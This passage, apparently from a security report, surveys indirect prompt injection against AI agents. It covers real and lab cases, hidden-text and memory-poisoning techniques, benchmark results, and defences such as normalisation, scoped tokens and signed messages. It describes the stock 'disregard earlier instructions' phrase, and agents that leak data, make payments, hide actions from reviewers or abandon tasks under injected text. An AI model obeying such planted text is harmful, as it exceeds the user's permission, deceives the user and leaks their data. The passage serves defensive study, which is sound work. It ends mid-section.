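Criminals have started to plant injections, but there is little published evidence of harm. In December 2025 Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a page selling fake "military glasses" that contained 24 separate injection attempts meant to make AI ad reviewers approve it. The company called it the first reported real-world case of its kind, and said it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system. Its March 2026 report describes twelve live cases, several of which tried to make an agent buy running shoes or a subscription, make a donation, or transfer $5,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten cases found by Forcepoint, including attempts to commit fraud, destroy data and steal access keys. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani considers the risk low for a browser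 assistant that can only summarise.

The fake software documentation page that Zscaler reported had hidden text telling agents that an error would go away once they bought a $3 developer licence. Zscaler connected the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories that lead to similar sites. One of those sites is the running-shoe shop on Palo Alto Networks' list, so at least some of the reported sites belong to a single operation.

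Zscaler tested the page on an agent it built with a browser and a payment tool, using no spending limit and no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four are old by late 2026. An approval step before each payment would have given the user a chance to stop it.

Zscaler documents no agent outside its own laboratory that paid. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received real payments, but they were larger than the listed price, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't have shown that an agent had paid, because the page offered the same licence to human visitors.

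Accounts of the same research have reported this as actual harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen software and services for indirect prompt injection on sale in underground forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Sellers evidently expect customers, but the advertisements don't prove that the products work. Proofpoint adds that attackers still rely heavily on methods that target people, because those remain effective. The lack of a documented victim is only weak evidence of safety, since few users would investigate a $3 charge and companies have little reason to publicise one.

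### Text that people do not see

Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 used text that a person would miss or not understand. Of the 15,387 live injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Styling hid a further 18%, and the researchers could confirm only 236 as visible. In Palo Alto Networks' data, by contrast, plain visible text was the most common method, at 38%. The company was looking for attacks on web pages, while Khodayari and colleagues included thousands of headers that site owners had addressed to scrapers.

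Hidden text works because the person and the model receive different versions of the same item. Normalisation converts the item so that both get the same content.

| Item | What the person gets | What the model gets | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with hidden text | The page as the browser draws it | Text taken from the page's source | Draw the page first and keep only text a reader could see |
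| Headers, comments and metadata | Nothing | The raw response, if the fetching tool passes it on | Remove these parts in the fetching tool |
| PDF or word-processor file | The page as printed | The stored text, including white text on white | Recognise the text from an image of the page and compare it with the stored text |
| Text with invisible Unicode characters | Ordinary words or nothing | A code for every character | Remove or flag characters with no visible form |
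| Screenshot with faint text | A picture in which the text blends into the background | Pixel values that still differ slightly | Remove contrasts too weak for a person to notice |
| Large image | The full-size picture | A smaller copy | Show the user the smaller copy |
| Audio | The sounds the ear picks out | Measurements of the whole signal | Limit the signal to the range of speech and pass on a transcript |

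Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces the old white-text trick to site owners who hid keywords from readers to improve their search rankings.

Common ways of preparing a page for a model can make hidden text more effective. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections they had found to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs (8% for small models) when they received the page as plain text. The rate was 1.1% with the full HTML, which shows that the text was in a comment or hidden by styling, and 0.2% with the raw response, including headers.

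Part of that difference arises because the longer formats exceeded the models' context windows in 20% to 26% of runs, so the models gave no answer. The fourth format, a structured snapshot of the page as the browser draws it, gives a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of its runs failed. Its rate was again 1.1%. A program that converts pages to plain text should therefore remove the hidden parts first, while it can still identify them. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models were only summarizing pages and had no tools, so the rates don't apply directly to agents that can act.

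Unicode includes invisible characters and characters that change the direction of text. Palo Alto Networks found attackers placing invisible characters between the letters of ordinary words, so that a keyword filter misses the word but a model often still recognises it. Attackers also swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Removing every invisible character would damage legitimate text, since Persian, several Indian scripts and many emoji depend on some of them. A filter that cleans the text therefore needs rules for each script, and it should run before any keyword check.

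Agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots, which leave out text that the browser doesn't draw and so remove one place to hide instructions. However, filters that check a page's source miss words inside an image. Models that accept images read any text in them. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments with printed signs that models may take this text as a command without verifying its origin. A program can run text recognition on each image and check the result like any other untrusted text.

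Many programs shrink large images before passing them to the model, and an attacker can design an image so that text appears only in the smaller copy. This works because some shrinking methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on several Google products in 2025 and advised developers to show users exactly the image that the model receives. Methods that average over all the old pixels make the attack harder, and refusing oversized images removes the need to shrink them.

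The simplest audio attack is speech that a person hears but ignores, such as a voice in the background of a video. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can also adjust a recording so that it sounds normal to a listener but steers the model's answer. Recompressing the recording or limiting its frequencies tends to disrupt these adjustments, although an attacker who expects this can allow for it. A transcript from a separate speech recogniser lets a person read what the agent will act on, but it doesn't make the words trustworthy.

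All these checks have to run on the copy the model will read. The fake advertisement for military glasses used a script to add some of its hidden text after a delay, so an early scan would miss that text. Servers can also tell agents and people apart. In Andrews' survey, 139 sites sent a header showing whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 had correctly classified the crawler as one. Such a site can send the agent a different page from the one its user would see, so a user who opens the same address to check will find nothing wrong.

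## Tool results and messages from other agents

Everything the office assistant looks up reaches the model as the result of a tool call, including web pages, emails, support tickets, customer records and error messages from failed searches. The company runs many of these tools, but their results can still contain text written by strangers. When several agents share a job, one can pass that text to another.

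### Trusted tools that return untrusted text

Agents typically follow the ReAct pattern, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The model writes a thought before each tool call, receives the result as an "observation", and reads it to decide what to do next. This helps an attacker whose text in the observation proposes a next step.

| Tool | Who runs it | Whose words it can return |
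|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | The support department | Whoever opened the ticket |
| Customer database | The sales department | A customer who once filled in a form |
| File listing | The IT department | Anyone who named an uploaded file |
| Date converter | The agent's developer | Whoever wrote the invalid date that the error message quotes |
| Log search | The IT department | Anyone whose request the system recorded |

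Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the software that runs the tools among the components on which the system's security depends, but they treat the tools' output as untrusted.

### InjecAgent

Trust can also differ between the fields of a single result. In a review of a dentist, for example, the reviewer writes the text freely but can't put a sentence into the star rating. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used this distinction to build *INJECAGENT*, an early benchmark of indirect prompt injection. They went through 330 tools from earlier research and found 17 whose results include text that outsiders could edit, such as product reviews and shared notes. For each tool, they prepared one user request and one result with a gap in an editable field. Filling each gap with each of 62 attacker instructions gave 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions were for direct harm, such as transferring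 money or unlocking a front door, and 32 were for stealing data and emailing it to the attacker.

GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. The rate rose to 47% when the attacker added a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. For a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool calling, the rate was about 7% with or without the phrase. On Claude 2, the phrase lowered the rate from 11% to 3%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise.

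Zhan and colleagues measured the two steps of data theft separately. GPT-4 fetched the private data in 33% of cases, and once it had the data, it sent it 98% of the time. A check on the outgoing email would therefore have had to come from outside the model.

Every test started after the agent had received the poisoned result, so the 24% is the chance that the model follows an injection it has already read. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to read one. The models tested are also long obsolete.

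### Where in the run the injection arrives

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) measured both chances on 20 office tasks, each with a planned sequence of three tools. In each run, one tool's result contained an injection. The attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a call to a tool that takes an action. The 460 runs varied the position of the injection, the model, the wording and the maximum number of turns.

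The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per row.

| Result with the injection | Agent got that far | Agent followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

As with retrieved passages, the success rate is the product of two factors. For the first result it is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, and for the second it is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. Most of the decline comes from the first factor, because the agent often finished before reading the injection. For instance, when the user asked about the week's meetings, the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that held the injection.

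The second factor fell too, from 67% to 57% and then 29%. Rashidi suggests, among other explanations, that harmless results build up a context in which an injection looks out of place. Seven runs per position are too few to tell which is right, and in one of the two successes at the third position the agent had called that tool first. The zeros in the last two rows are even weaker evidence of safety. No task needed a fourth tool, so the agent reached one only by making extra calls. An agent that makes hundreds of calls for one request may behave quite differently.

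Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection. However, in nine of the 20 runs with the injection in the first tool result, it called no tools, so the injection never reached it. An agent that avoids its tools also isn't much use. In the other 11 runs, it called at least one tool and didn't act on the injection, so only those 11 count as resistance.

The injection's wording seemed to affect how often it worked. When the injection was in the first result, GPT-4o mini followed a plain request in 25% of runs, one that claimed to help the user in 55%, one that claimed authority in 60% and one that assigned the model a new role in 75%. Rashidi compared each style only with the authority style and found no statistically significant difference. But the gap between the new-role style, with 15 successes, and the plain request, with 5, is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.004).

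Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns made almost no difference. With three turns, the agent could still read the first result and act on it, and the tasks were too short for extra turns to matter much.

Rashidi proposes checking only the first tool result when checks use a lot of resources, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks happened there. This seems unwise. In the file tasks, the second result was more dangerous, with three successful attacks in four runs, and an attacker who knew about the rule could target a later result.

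### The Azure DevOps case

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Developers propose a change by opening a pull request with a written description, and a colleague reviews it. Microsoft's official MCP server lets coding agents read these requests and work with other parts of the service. The agent acts with the permissions of the developer who runs it.

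In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that hidden text in a pull request could make a reviewer's agent leak confidential information. *Invisible Ink* (2026), by the security company Secure.com, describes the attack. The attacker, a contributor with access to one project, hid instructions in a comment within the pull request's description. The pull request's web page doesn't display such comments, but the MCP server passed them to the agent in full. When the reviewer asked the agent to review the change, the agent ran a release process in a project the attacker couldn't access, read a confidential wiki page and posted the contents where the attacker could see them. The attacker also instructed the agent to leave all this out of its report to the reviewer. Manifold got the attack to work with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

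The tool was genuine and worked as designed, and the agent acted within the reviewer's permissions. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also stresses that the agent reached sensitive data with the developer's own permissions. Reviewers are often senior staff with access to many projects, which makes their agents attractive targets.

Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting to the server. It puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can tell data from instructions. The server marked wiki pages and the output of automated builds, but not pull request descriptions. Microsoft had acknowledged the report but released no fix by 22 July, according to *Invisible Ink*.

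Marking the descriptions too would close the gap in coverage, although the model could still ignore the markers. Removing hidden comments before the agent reads the text would stop this version of the attack. A more dependable fix is to give the agent a token, or access key, that works only for the project under review, and to load only the tools that a review needs. Such a token would have blocked the release in the other project even if the attack had completely fooled the model. These limits matter most where an agent reviews every new pull request automatically, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to request a review.

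### What one agent can know about another

Suppose the company splits the office assistant into two agents, one that reads mail and one that controls the door. A stranger writes that a technician is coming at six and that reception has approved the visit. The mail agent summarises this as "technician due at six, approved by reception" and passes it on. The door agent receives a message from another company agent, with no sign that the claim about reception came from a stranger. A filter for injected commands would find nothing, as with the restructuring email.

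*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) begins with a similar scenario in a system of six agents. A compliance agent reads a poisoned tool result and reports an approval to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. The orchestrator trusts the report and forwards it without a second check. The forwarded report contains the approval that the attacker's text caused, but not the text itself.

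The receiving model has little evidence of who sent a message, since the sender's name is just more text in its context. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a message written in the style of an orchestrator may influence the model however it is labeled. Chat formats don't always help either. OpenAI's harmony format, for example, has no role specifically for another agent. Putting such messages under "user" gives them a good deal of authority, but if a developer puts them under "tool", agents may ignore legitimate assignments.

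The surrounding program can verify which agent sent a message and whether it was altered in transit, but these checks can't show whether the sender had been manipulated.

### Experiments on spread

Researchers have studied messages between agents far less than tool results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found many benchmarks for tool responses, while communication between agents was "largely understudied". Injections that spread from agent to agent were among the attacks that existing defences covered least.

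In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an injection could spread through a mock assistant's emails. The Morris II study later measured such spread among email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when they write replies. The researchers used 2,000 public emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The planted text made the model copy it into new emails along with private information. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. This was a controlled test, and the study doesn't document a worm on real email systems. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the Prompt Infection study showed that instructions can also spread through direct messages between models.

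In a more recent study, *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found spread harder to achieve. They put six coding agents to work on a shared project and gave one a system prompt that assigned it a cause and told it to win over the others. At first, this agent could only send direct messages. The researchers used another model to rewrite the prompt over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. After 30 turns per agent, they counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the cause.

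Harmless causes spread more easily between agents than harmful ones. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and started a project on it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune to a campaign for AI supremacy, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible. In one run, the converted agents abandoned their programming task. The resistant models seem to have reacted to the content of the messages, which is only partly reassuring because an attacker can make a harmful request look like routine work.

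In a second arrangement, the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which would have to convert the rest, and the cause rarely spread past that second agent. But the prompts had evolved in the first arrangement, where it mattered less whether converted agents passed the cause on, so prompts evolved in the second might spread further. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' system prompts made the agents almost completely immune.

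This attack differs from Morris II partly in how the text spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in systems with a shared, searchable memory, the software stores and returns the attacker's text word for word. In their experiment, agents had to be persuaded and then had to choose to persuade others. The attacker also controlled one agent's system prompt, which is an unusual advantage. Someone who can only write an email would first have to take over an agent that reads it.

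### What signed messages solve

A program can cryptographically sign every message, much as suppliers could sign their tool definitions. Paul and Nandy tested this in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 injected texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all of which are old by late 2026. They reported the highest success rate among the three models.

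| Defence | Attacks through tool results | Attacks through messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 43% | 31% |
| With signed messages | 43% | 2.8% |
| With filters on each agent's inputs and outputs | 9.5% | 31% |

As expected, signing did not prevent attacks through tool results. A ticket system can sign a ticket that a stranger wrote, but the signature only confirms that the ticket came from that system.

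The 2.8% is harder to interpret. In one of the attacks in this group, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it would sign as usual with a valid signature. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to the fact that injected instructions can't forge signatures. That fits messages inserted into the channel from outside or sent under another agent's name, but it doesn't explain how a signature would stop a genuine agent from passing on instructions from a poisoned document. The low figure may therefore depend on how they simulated the attacks.

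The filters showed the opposite pattern. They also checked messages between agents, but attacks sent that way still succeeded 31% of the time. This may be because the filters look for text that gives instructions, and agents that divide up work send each other instructions all the time.

Paul and Nandy's messages also carried a provenance record listing the agent that started the message, the task it belonged to and everyone who had contributed. This could help with the technician's visit if the record also covered outside sources. The program could then detect that the summary drew on a stranger's email and refuse to open the door, however the mail agent had phrased the summary. The program has to keep the record itself, because a model that writes its own summary can leave out where the information came from.

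## Scratchpads, plans and memory

An agent reads some text that it wrote itself. The office assistant keeps a running record of each task, may write itself a to-do list, shortens the record when it gets too long, and saves notes for later sessions. If a stranger's email influenced any of this writing, the model later reads the stranger's claims in its own words.

### The record the agent rereads

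*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating thoughts, actions and observations. The scratchpad is the running record of these steps. The table shows one from a fictional run in which a user has asked the assistant to prepare tomorrow's visitor list.

| Entry | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | Model | I should look for visits in the inbox |
| Action 1 | Model | Search the mail for "visit" |
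| Observation 1 | A stranger, through the mail tool | An email stating that reception has approved a technician for six o'clock |
| Thought 2 | Model | Reception has approved the technician, so the visit belongs on the list |
| Action 2 | Model | Add the technician to the visitor list |
| Observation 2 | Visitor-list tool | Entry saved |

The program resends the whole record at every step, so by the third thought the claim about reception is in the context twice, once in a stranger's email and once as the model's own conclusion. OpenAI's harmony format ranks the model's earlier output above tool results, so the second copy ranks above the first. Deleting the email from the record would leave the second copy in place. Yao and colleagues point out that a thought doesn't affect the environment and so brings back no observation. The program therefore doesn't test a false thought the way it tests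 a call to a nonexistent tool.

### Writing the agent's first thought for it

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) measured how far a thought commits an agent to an action. They used the 510 direct-harm cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. In the ordinary condition, the agent read an injected instruction in a tool result and then wrote its own thought. In the thought-injection condition, the researchers wrote that thought for the agent, included the attacker's action in it, and let the agent continue.

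| Model | Agent writes the thought | Researchers write the thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.3% | 95.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 30.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 77.6% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 87.8% |

GPT-4o mini usually rejected the attack when it wrote its own thought, but almost never did so when the thought contained the attacker's action. The models seem to do most of their judging while they write the thought. The exact attack success rates are less certain. In the paper's text, all four models exceed 83% with an injected thought, but the paper's table contradicts this. The rates also leave out runs with malformed output, which made up nearly half of Llama 3.1's ordinary runs. Counting those runs as failed attacks would lower its rate from 70.5% to about 36%.

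Thought injection requires an attacker who can write into the model's own output. Someone who controls only an email or a web page can't do that, so the experiment shows what happens after a model has accepted an instruction, not how often it accepts one. Nakash and colleagues also tested an attack that required control of only the tool result. Pairing the harmful instruction with a harmless request, such as a small calculation, raised the mean success rate from 42% to 82%. They explain that the harmless request helps the harmful one get into the agent's thought.

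This makes right after the thought a natural place for a check. Asking the agent to reflect on the safety of each thought barely helped, lowering the mean success rate of the ordinary attack from 42% to 38%. Agents sometimes expressed doubts but went ahead anyway. A separate model that judged whether each thought was safe reduced the rate to 4%, but it also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. All the models are old as of late 2026.

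Many agents also have a reflection step, in which they review their output or reasoning before finishing. In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues counted no papers that attacked this step, partly because of how they sorted the papers. They describe one attack that changes the tone of retrieved text so that the agent checks its work too little or too much, but they count it as an attack on reasoning. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) has since tested attacks on the reflection loop, and all three kinds of agent loop it covered were vulnerable.

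### Stores that outlive a step

The scratchpad is the shortest-lived of four places where an agent keeps its own text.

| Store | Usual lifetime | What an outsider's text becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | One run | A tool result, and then part of the model's thoughts |
| Plan or to-do file | One task, or longer if the file stays in the project | An item on the list |
| Context summary | Until the next summary or the end of the conversation | A sentence about what has happened so far |
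| Long-term memory | Until someone deletes it | A fact about the user, a preference or a rule |

Because a plan lists things to do, an agent that reopens one tends to treat its contents as instructions. If the assistant reads the technician's email and adds "let technician in at six" to its to-do file, the item looks the same as one that came from the user.

Replacing an overlong history with a summary is riskier than it looks, because the summary can hide where a claim came from. It may leave out the injected text, which ends the attack. It may also keep the injected claim and drop the source, because "reception approved the technician" is shorter than an account of who said so and where. The role labels around the original messages are lost too, and any later check that compares an action with the untrusted text no longer has that text to use. A sensible program would keep the full history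 outside the context, copy the user's request into the summary word for word, and mark the parts of the summary that draw on tool results.

Shahriar and colleagues found that the stages that carry information between steps, including planning, remain largely untested. Long-term memory is the exception in 2026.

### How a false memory takes effect

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, describes the process with two formulas. When session t ends, the program updates the memory:

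Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the old memory, τₜ is the complete record of the session, and U is whatever the product does to extract, merge and save information. Before each session, the program looks up what might be useful for the user's new request xₜ:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The retrieval method ρ returns the memories cₜ, which go into the context. A poisoned tool result is part of τₜ, so it reaches the update U even if the agent ignored it during the session. From there the attack has to get through four stages:

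1. **Write.** The program or the model has to decide that the attacker's information is worth saving.
2. **Store.** The information has to survive merging, rewriting and deletion. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the saved version need not copy the attacker's words, so a search for the original text can miss it.
3. **Retrieve.** A later request has to bring the entry back.
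4. **Act.** The model has to change its answer or its tool calls because of the entry.

As with retrieved passages, the rates for the stages multiply, and a paper could truthfully report the rate for any one stage or for the whole attack. If the agent saves a false memory in 90% of attempts and it survives, a later request retrieves it in 30% of those cases, and the model acts on it in 70% of retrievals, the attack succeeds in 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 19%, of attempts.

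Researchers sometimes confuse the success rate for one stage of an attack with the rate for the whole attack. According to Shahriar and colleagues, AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, got its poisoned entries retrieved 81% of the time and succeeded from start to finish 63% of the time. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same attack a success rate of over 80%, although it warns elsewhere against this confusion.

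### What the attacks assume

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can put entries into the agent's memory or document collection. MINJA, from 2025, needs less access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, and sends requests that lead the agent to save false records there. Shahriar and colleagues report that the agent saved the false records 98% of the time and that the attack succeeded 77% of the time. MINJA wouldn't work on a personal assistant that only its owner can talk to.

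An outsider can plant false memories in such an assistant through the documents it reads. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants save invented facts about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts. Across the models tested, when an assistant retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. That range excludes cases where retrieval failed, so multiplying it by the 99.8% would overstate the danger.

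*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who can send one email and never sees the result. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. The researchers used a simulated assistant to train a model to write the emails. On 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against the personal agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

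Such agents often work in the background, for instance by checking the inbox every hour and notifying the user only of urgent messages. Their interfaces usually hide tool calls, including the one that saves a memory. Zhang and colleagues assume that users rarely look at the memory itself, which may be stored as files on a server or as vectors that people can't read.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Bad Memory*. They tested Claude Code and Codex with four models, and outside text rarely made the agents overwrite their own memory files. But they tried this only in an early exploration, without the specially trained emails that Zhang and colleagues used. The files also held standing instructions for the agent, which it may be less likely to overwrite than a notebook of facts about the user. In their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues wrote the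 malicious text directly into the files. This text could influence both the current session and later ones, though success rates varied widely between models and goals.

Other assumptions are harder to defend. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, because it needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop the attack.

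The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories shifted the answers of ten undefended agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories that came from tool results or other agents did more damage than those from user input. A second benchmark, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), found an average attack success rate of 50% across two agents. Attacks worked better the more readily an agent wrote to its memory and read from it, though that readiness also makes memory useful.

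### Memories full of genuine entries

Many experiments start with an empty memory, so the agent has no genuine entries to retrieve instead of the attacker's. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attack was meant to make the agent look up one patient's record when a clinician asked about another. The researchers then added six genuine entries to the memory before attacking, two of them about the targeted patient.

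| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The genuine entries appear to have helped in two ways. With GPT-4o mini, they took up places among the three retrieved entries, and the injection success rate fell from 100% to 27%. With Llama, the rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples. Retrieving ten entries restored much of the risk because there was room for both genuine and malicious entries.

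Having millions of records would not necessarily make a real hospital system much safer still, although Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect it to. The agent retrieves only entries that resemble the question, and nobody may have asked about a given patient before. PoisonedRAG succeeded in a collection of millions of texts for the same reason. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tested only one pair of patients and one question, and their agent compared entries letter by letter instead of by meaning.

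Genuine memories also can't crowd out a false one if the program loads memory without searching it. Claude Code, in a version tested in 2026, put the first 200 lines of its memory files into every session, so a false entry in those lines was loaded however many genuine ones surrounded it.

### Cases in real products

In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory when a user asked ChatGPT to read the page. The macOS app then sent the user's conversations, including later ones, to his server. He had reported the memory writes in May, and OpenAI had classed them as a safety issue instead of a security flaw. In September OpenAI stopped the app from leaking data this way, but an untrusted page could still plant a memory.

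MemoryTrap, which Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found in Claude Code, began with a software package. After a developer asked the agent to set up a project and approved the installation, a script in the package overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed configuration files to make the effect persist. Claude Code placed the memory in its system prompt, where the model treated it as the user's own rules. When the researchers asked where to store an access key, the poisoned agent recommended putting it in the shared source code and gave no warning.

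Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which lowers their authority but doesn't stop a script from editing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This argument is partly reasonable, since an attacker who can run scripts on a developer's machine can already do a great deal of harm. But editing the memories also made the attack persistent and let it deliver bad advice that seemed to come from a trusted assistant. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Habler also warns that a single poisoned memory can spread to other users and to the agents that a main agent starts.

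Ordinary companies have tried memory poisoning too. A February report by Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites. Each button is a link carrying a prompt for the visitor's assistant. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free plug-ins add such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to rank higher in AI answers.

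Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the memory. It notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The report does show that the technique appeals to established businesses, which probably regard it as marketing. The technique may also help less scrupulous people. Microsoft warns that an assistant that comes to trust a whole website may also trust what strangers write in the comments.

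### Controls for stored text

Each memory entry should include a record of its origin. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, explain why restricting untrusted sources isn't enough by itself. The restriction can limit what an email does today, but a rule saved from that email may return in a later session as trusted guidance. The rule may also take effect only under a certain condition, such as a question on a particular subject, so a test in the first session would find nothing. If the record of origin survives, the program can apply the old restriction to the new session. An office assistant that withholds the door tool after reading outside mail would then also withhold it after loading a memory based on outside mail. However, a cautious program has to mark everything saved in a session where it read any mail, which may be nearly everything.

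Zhang and colleagues' method depends on secrecy, so asking the user to confirm each new memory helps counter it. The program has to show the exact text it will save, because a manipulated model could misdescribe or omit it. When the agent runs in the background, the program can hold new memories until the user returns. People tire of such questions, so it makes sense to ask only about memories that draw on outside text or would change what the agent does.

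Expiry limits how long a false memory stays in storage, but age is a poor sign of falsehood. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built a defence that gave each entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and lowered it over time. The agent's own model helped to set the initial score. With GPT-4o mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate entries, including the genuine ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them malicious, and gave all 82 a perfect score. The filter at retrieval would have let them all through. Expiry works better when it depends on an entry's origin. For example, a note taken from a stranger's email could expire after a week unless the user keeps it.

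Users also need a list of memories that they can read and edit. Microsoft 365 Copilot has one in its settings, where users can delete single entries or switch memory off, and Microsoft advises people to check it after clicking a suspicious link. Few people will check it regularly, so an assistant could instead show, next to each answer, the memories it used, with their sources and dates. Someone who asks for a software recommendation would then see that the recommendation was based on a memory that came from a button on the seller's website.

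## Tool calls and network requests

All the sources described so far lead into the model's context. The way out, in an office assistant, is usually a tool call.

### How a tool call runs

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude read web pages, shows an example tool call with the tool's name and an input field containing the page's address. Before running a tool, the agent's program looks it up and checks that the arguments have the right format. This check rejects an email without a recipient but accepts one addressed to an attacker, because the attacker's address is correctly formatted.

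The model has no credentials of its own, so the tool runs with someone else's. Some tools use the user's sign-in, and others use a key that belongs to the application and may give access to far more than one user's data. Agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas clicks and types in the user's own browser, with the same data as the user, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). A mail server or bank generally can't distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

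Injected text can change whether the model calls a tool, which tool it calls, or what arguments it supplies. The table gives an example of each, using the fictional office assistant.

| What changes | What the user asked for | What the assistant does | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a call | A summary of today's mail | Sends an email | Withholding the email tool from summary tasks |
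| Which tool | A draft reply to a supplier | Sends the reply at once | Offering only the draft tool |
| The arguments | The March budget, emailed to Dana in finance | Emails the budget to an outside address that resembles Dana's | Checking the recipient |

An email sent to the wrong recipient is the hardest of these to notice, because the user asked for an email, the assistant has permission to send it, and one message appears in the sent folder at the expected time. Removing the email tool would prevent the leak, but the assistant could then no longer do what the user asked.

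### The confused deputy

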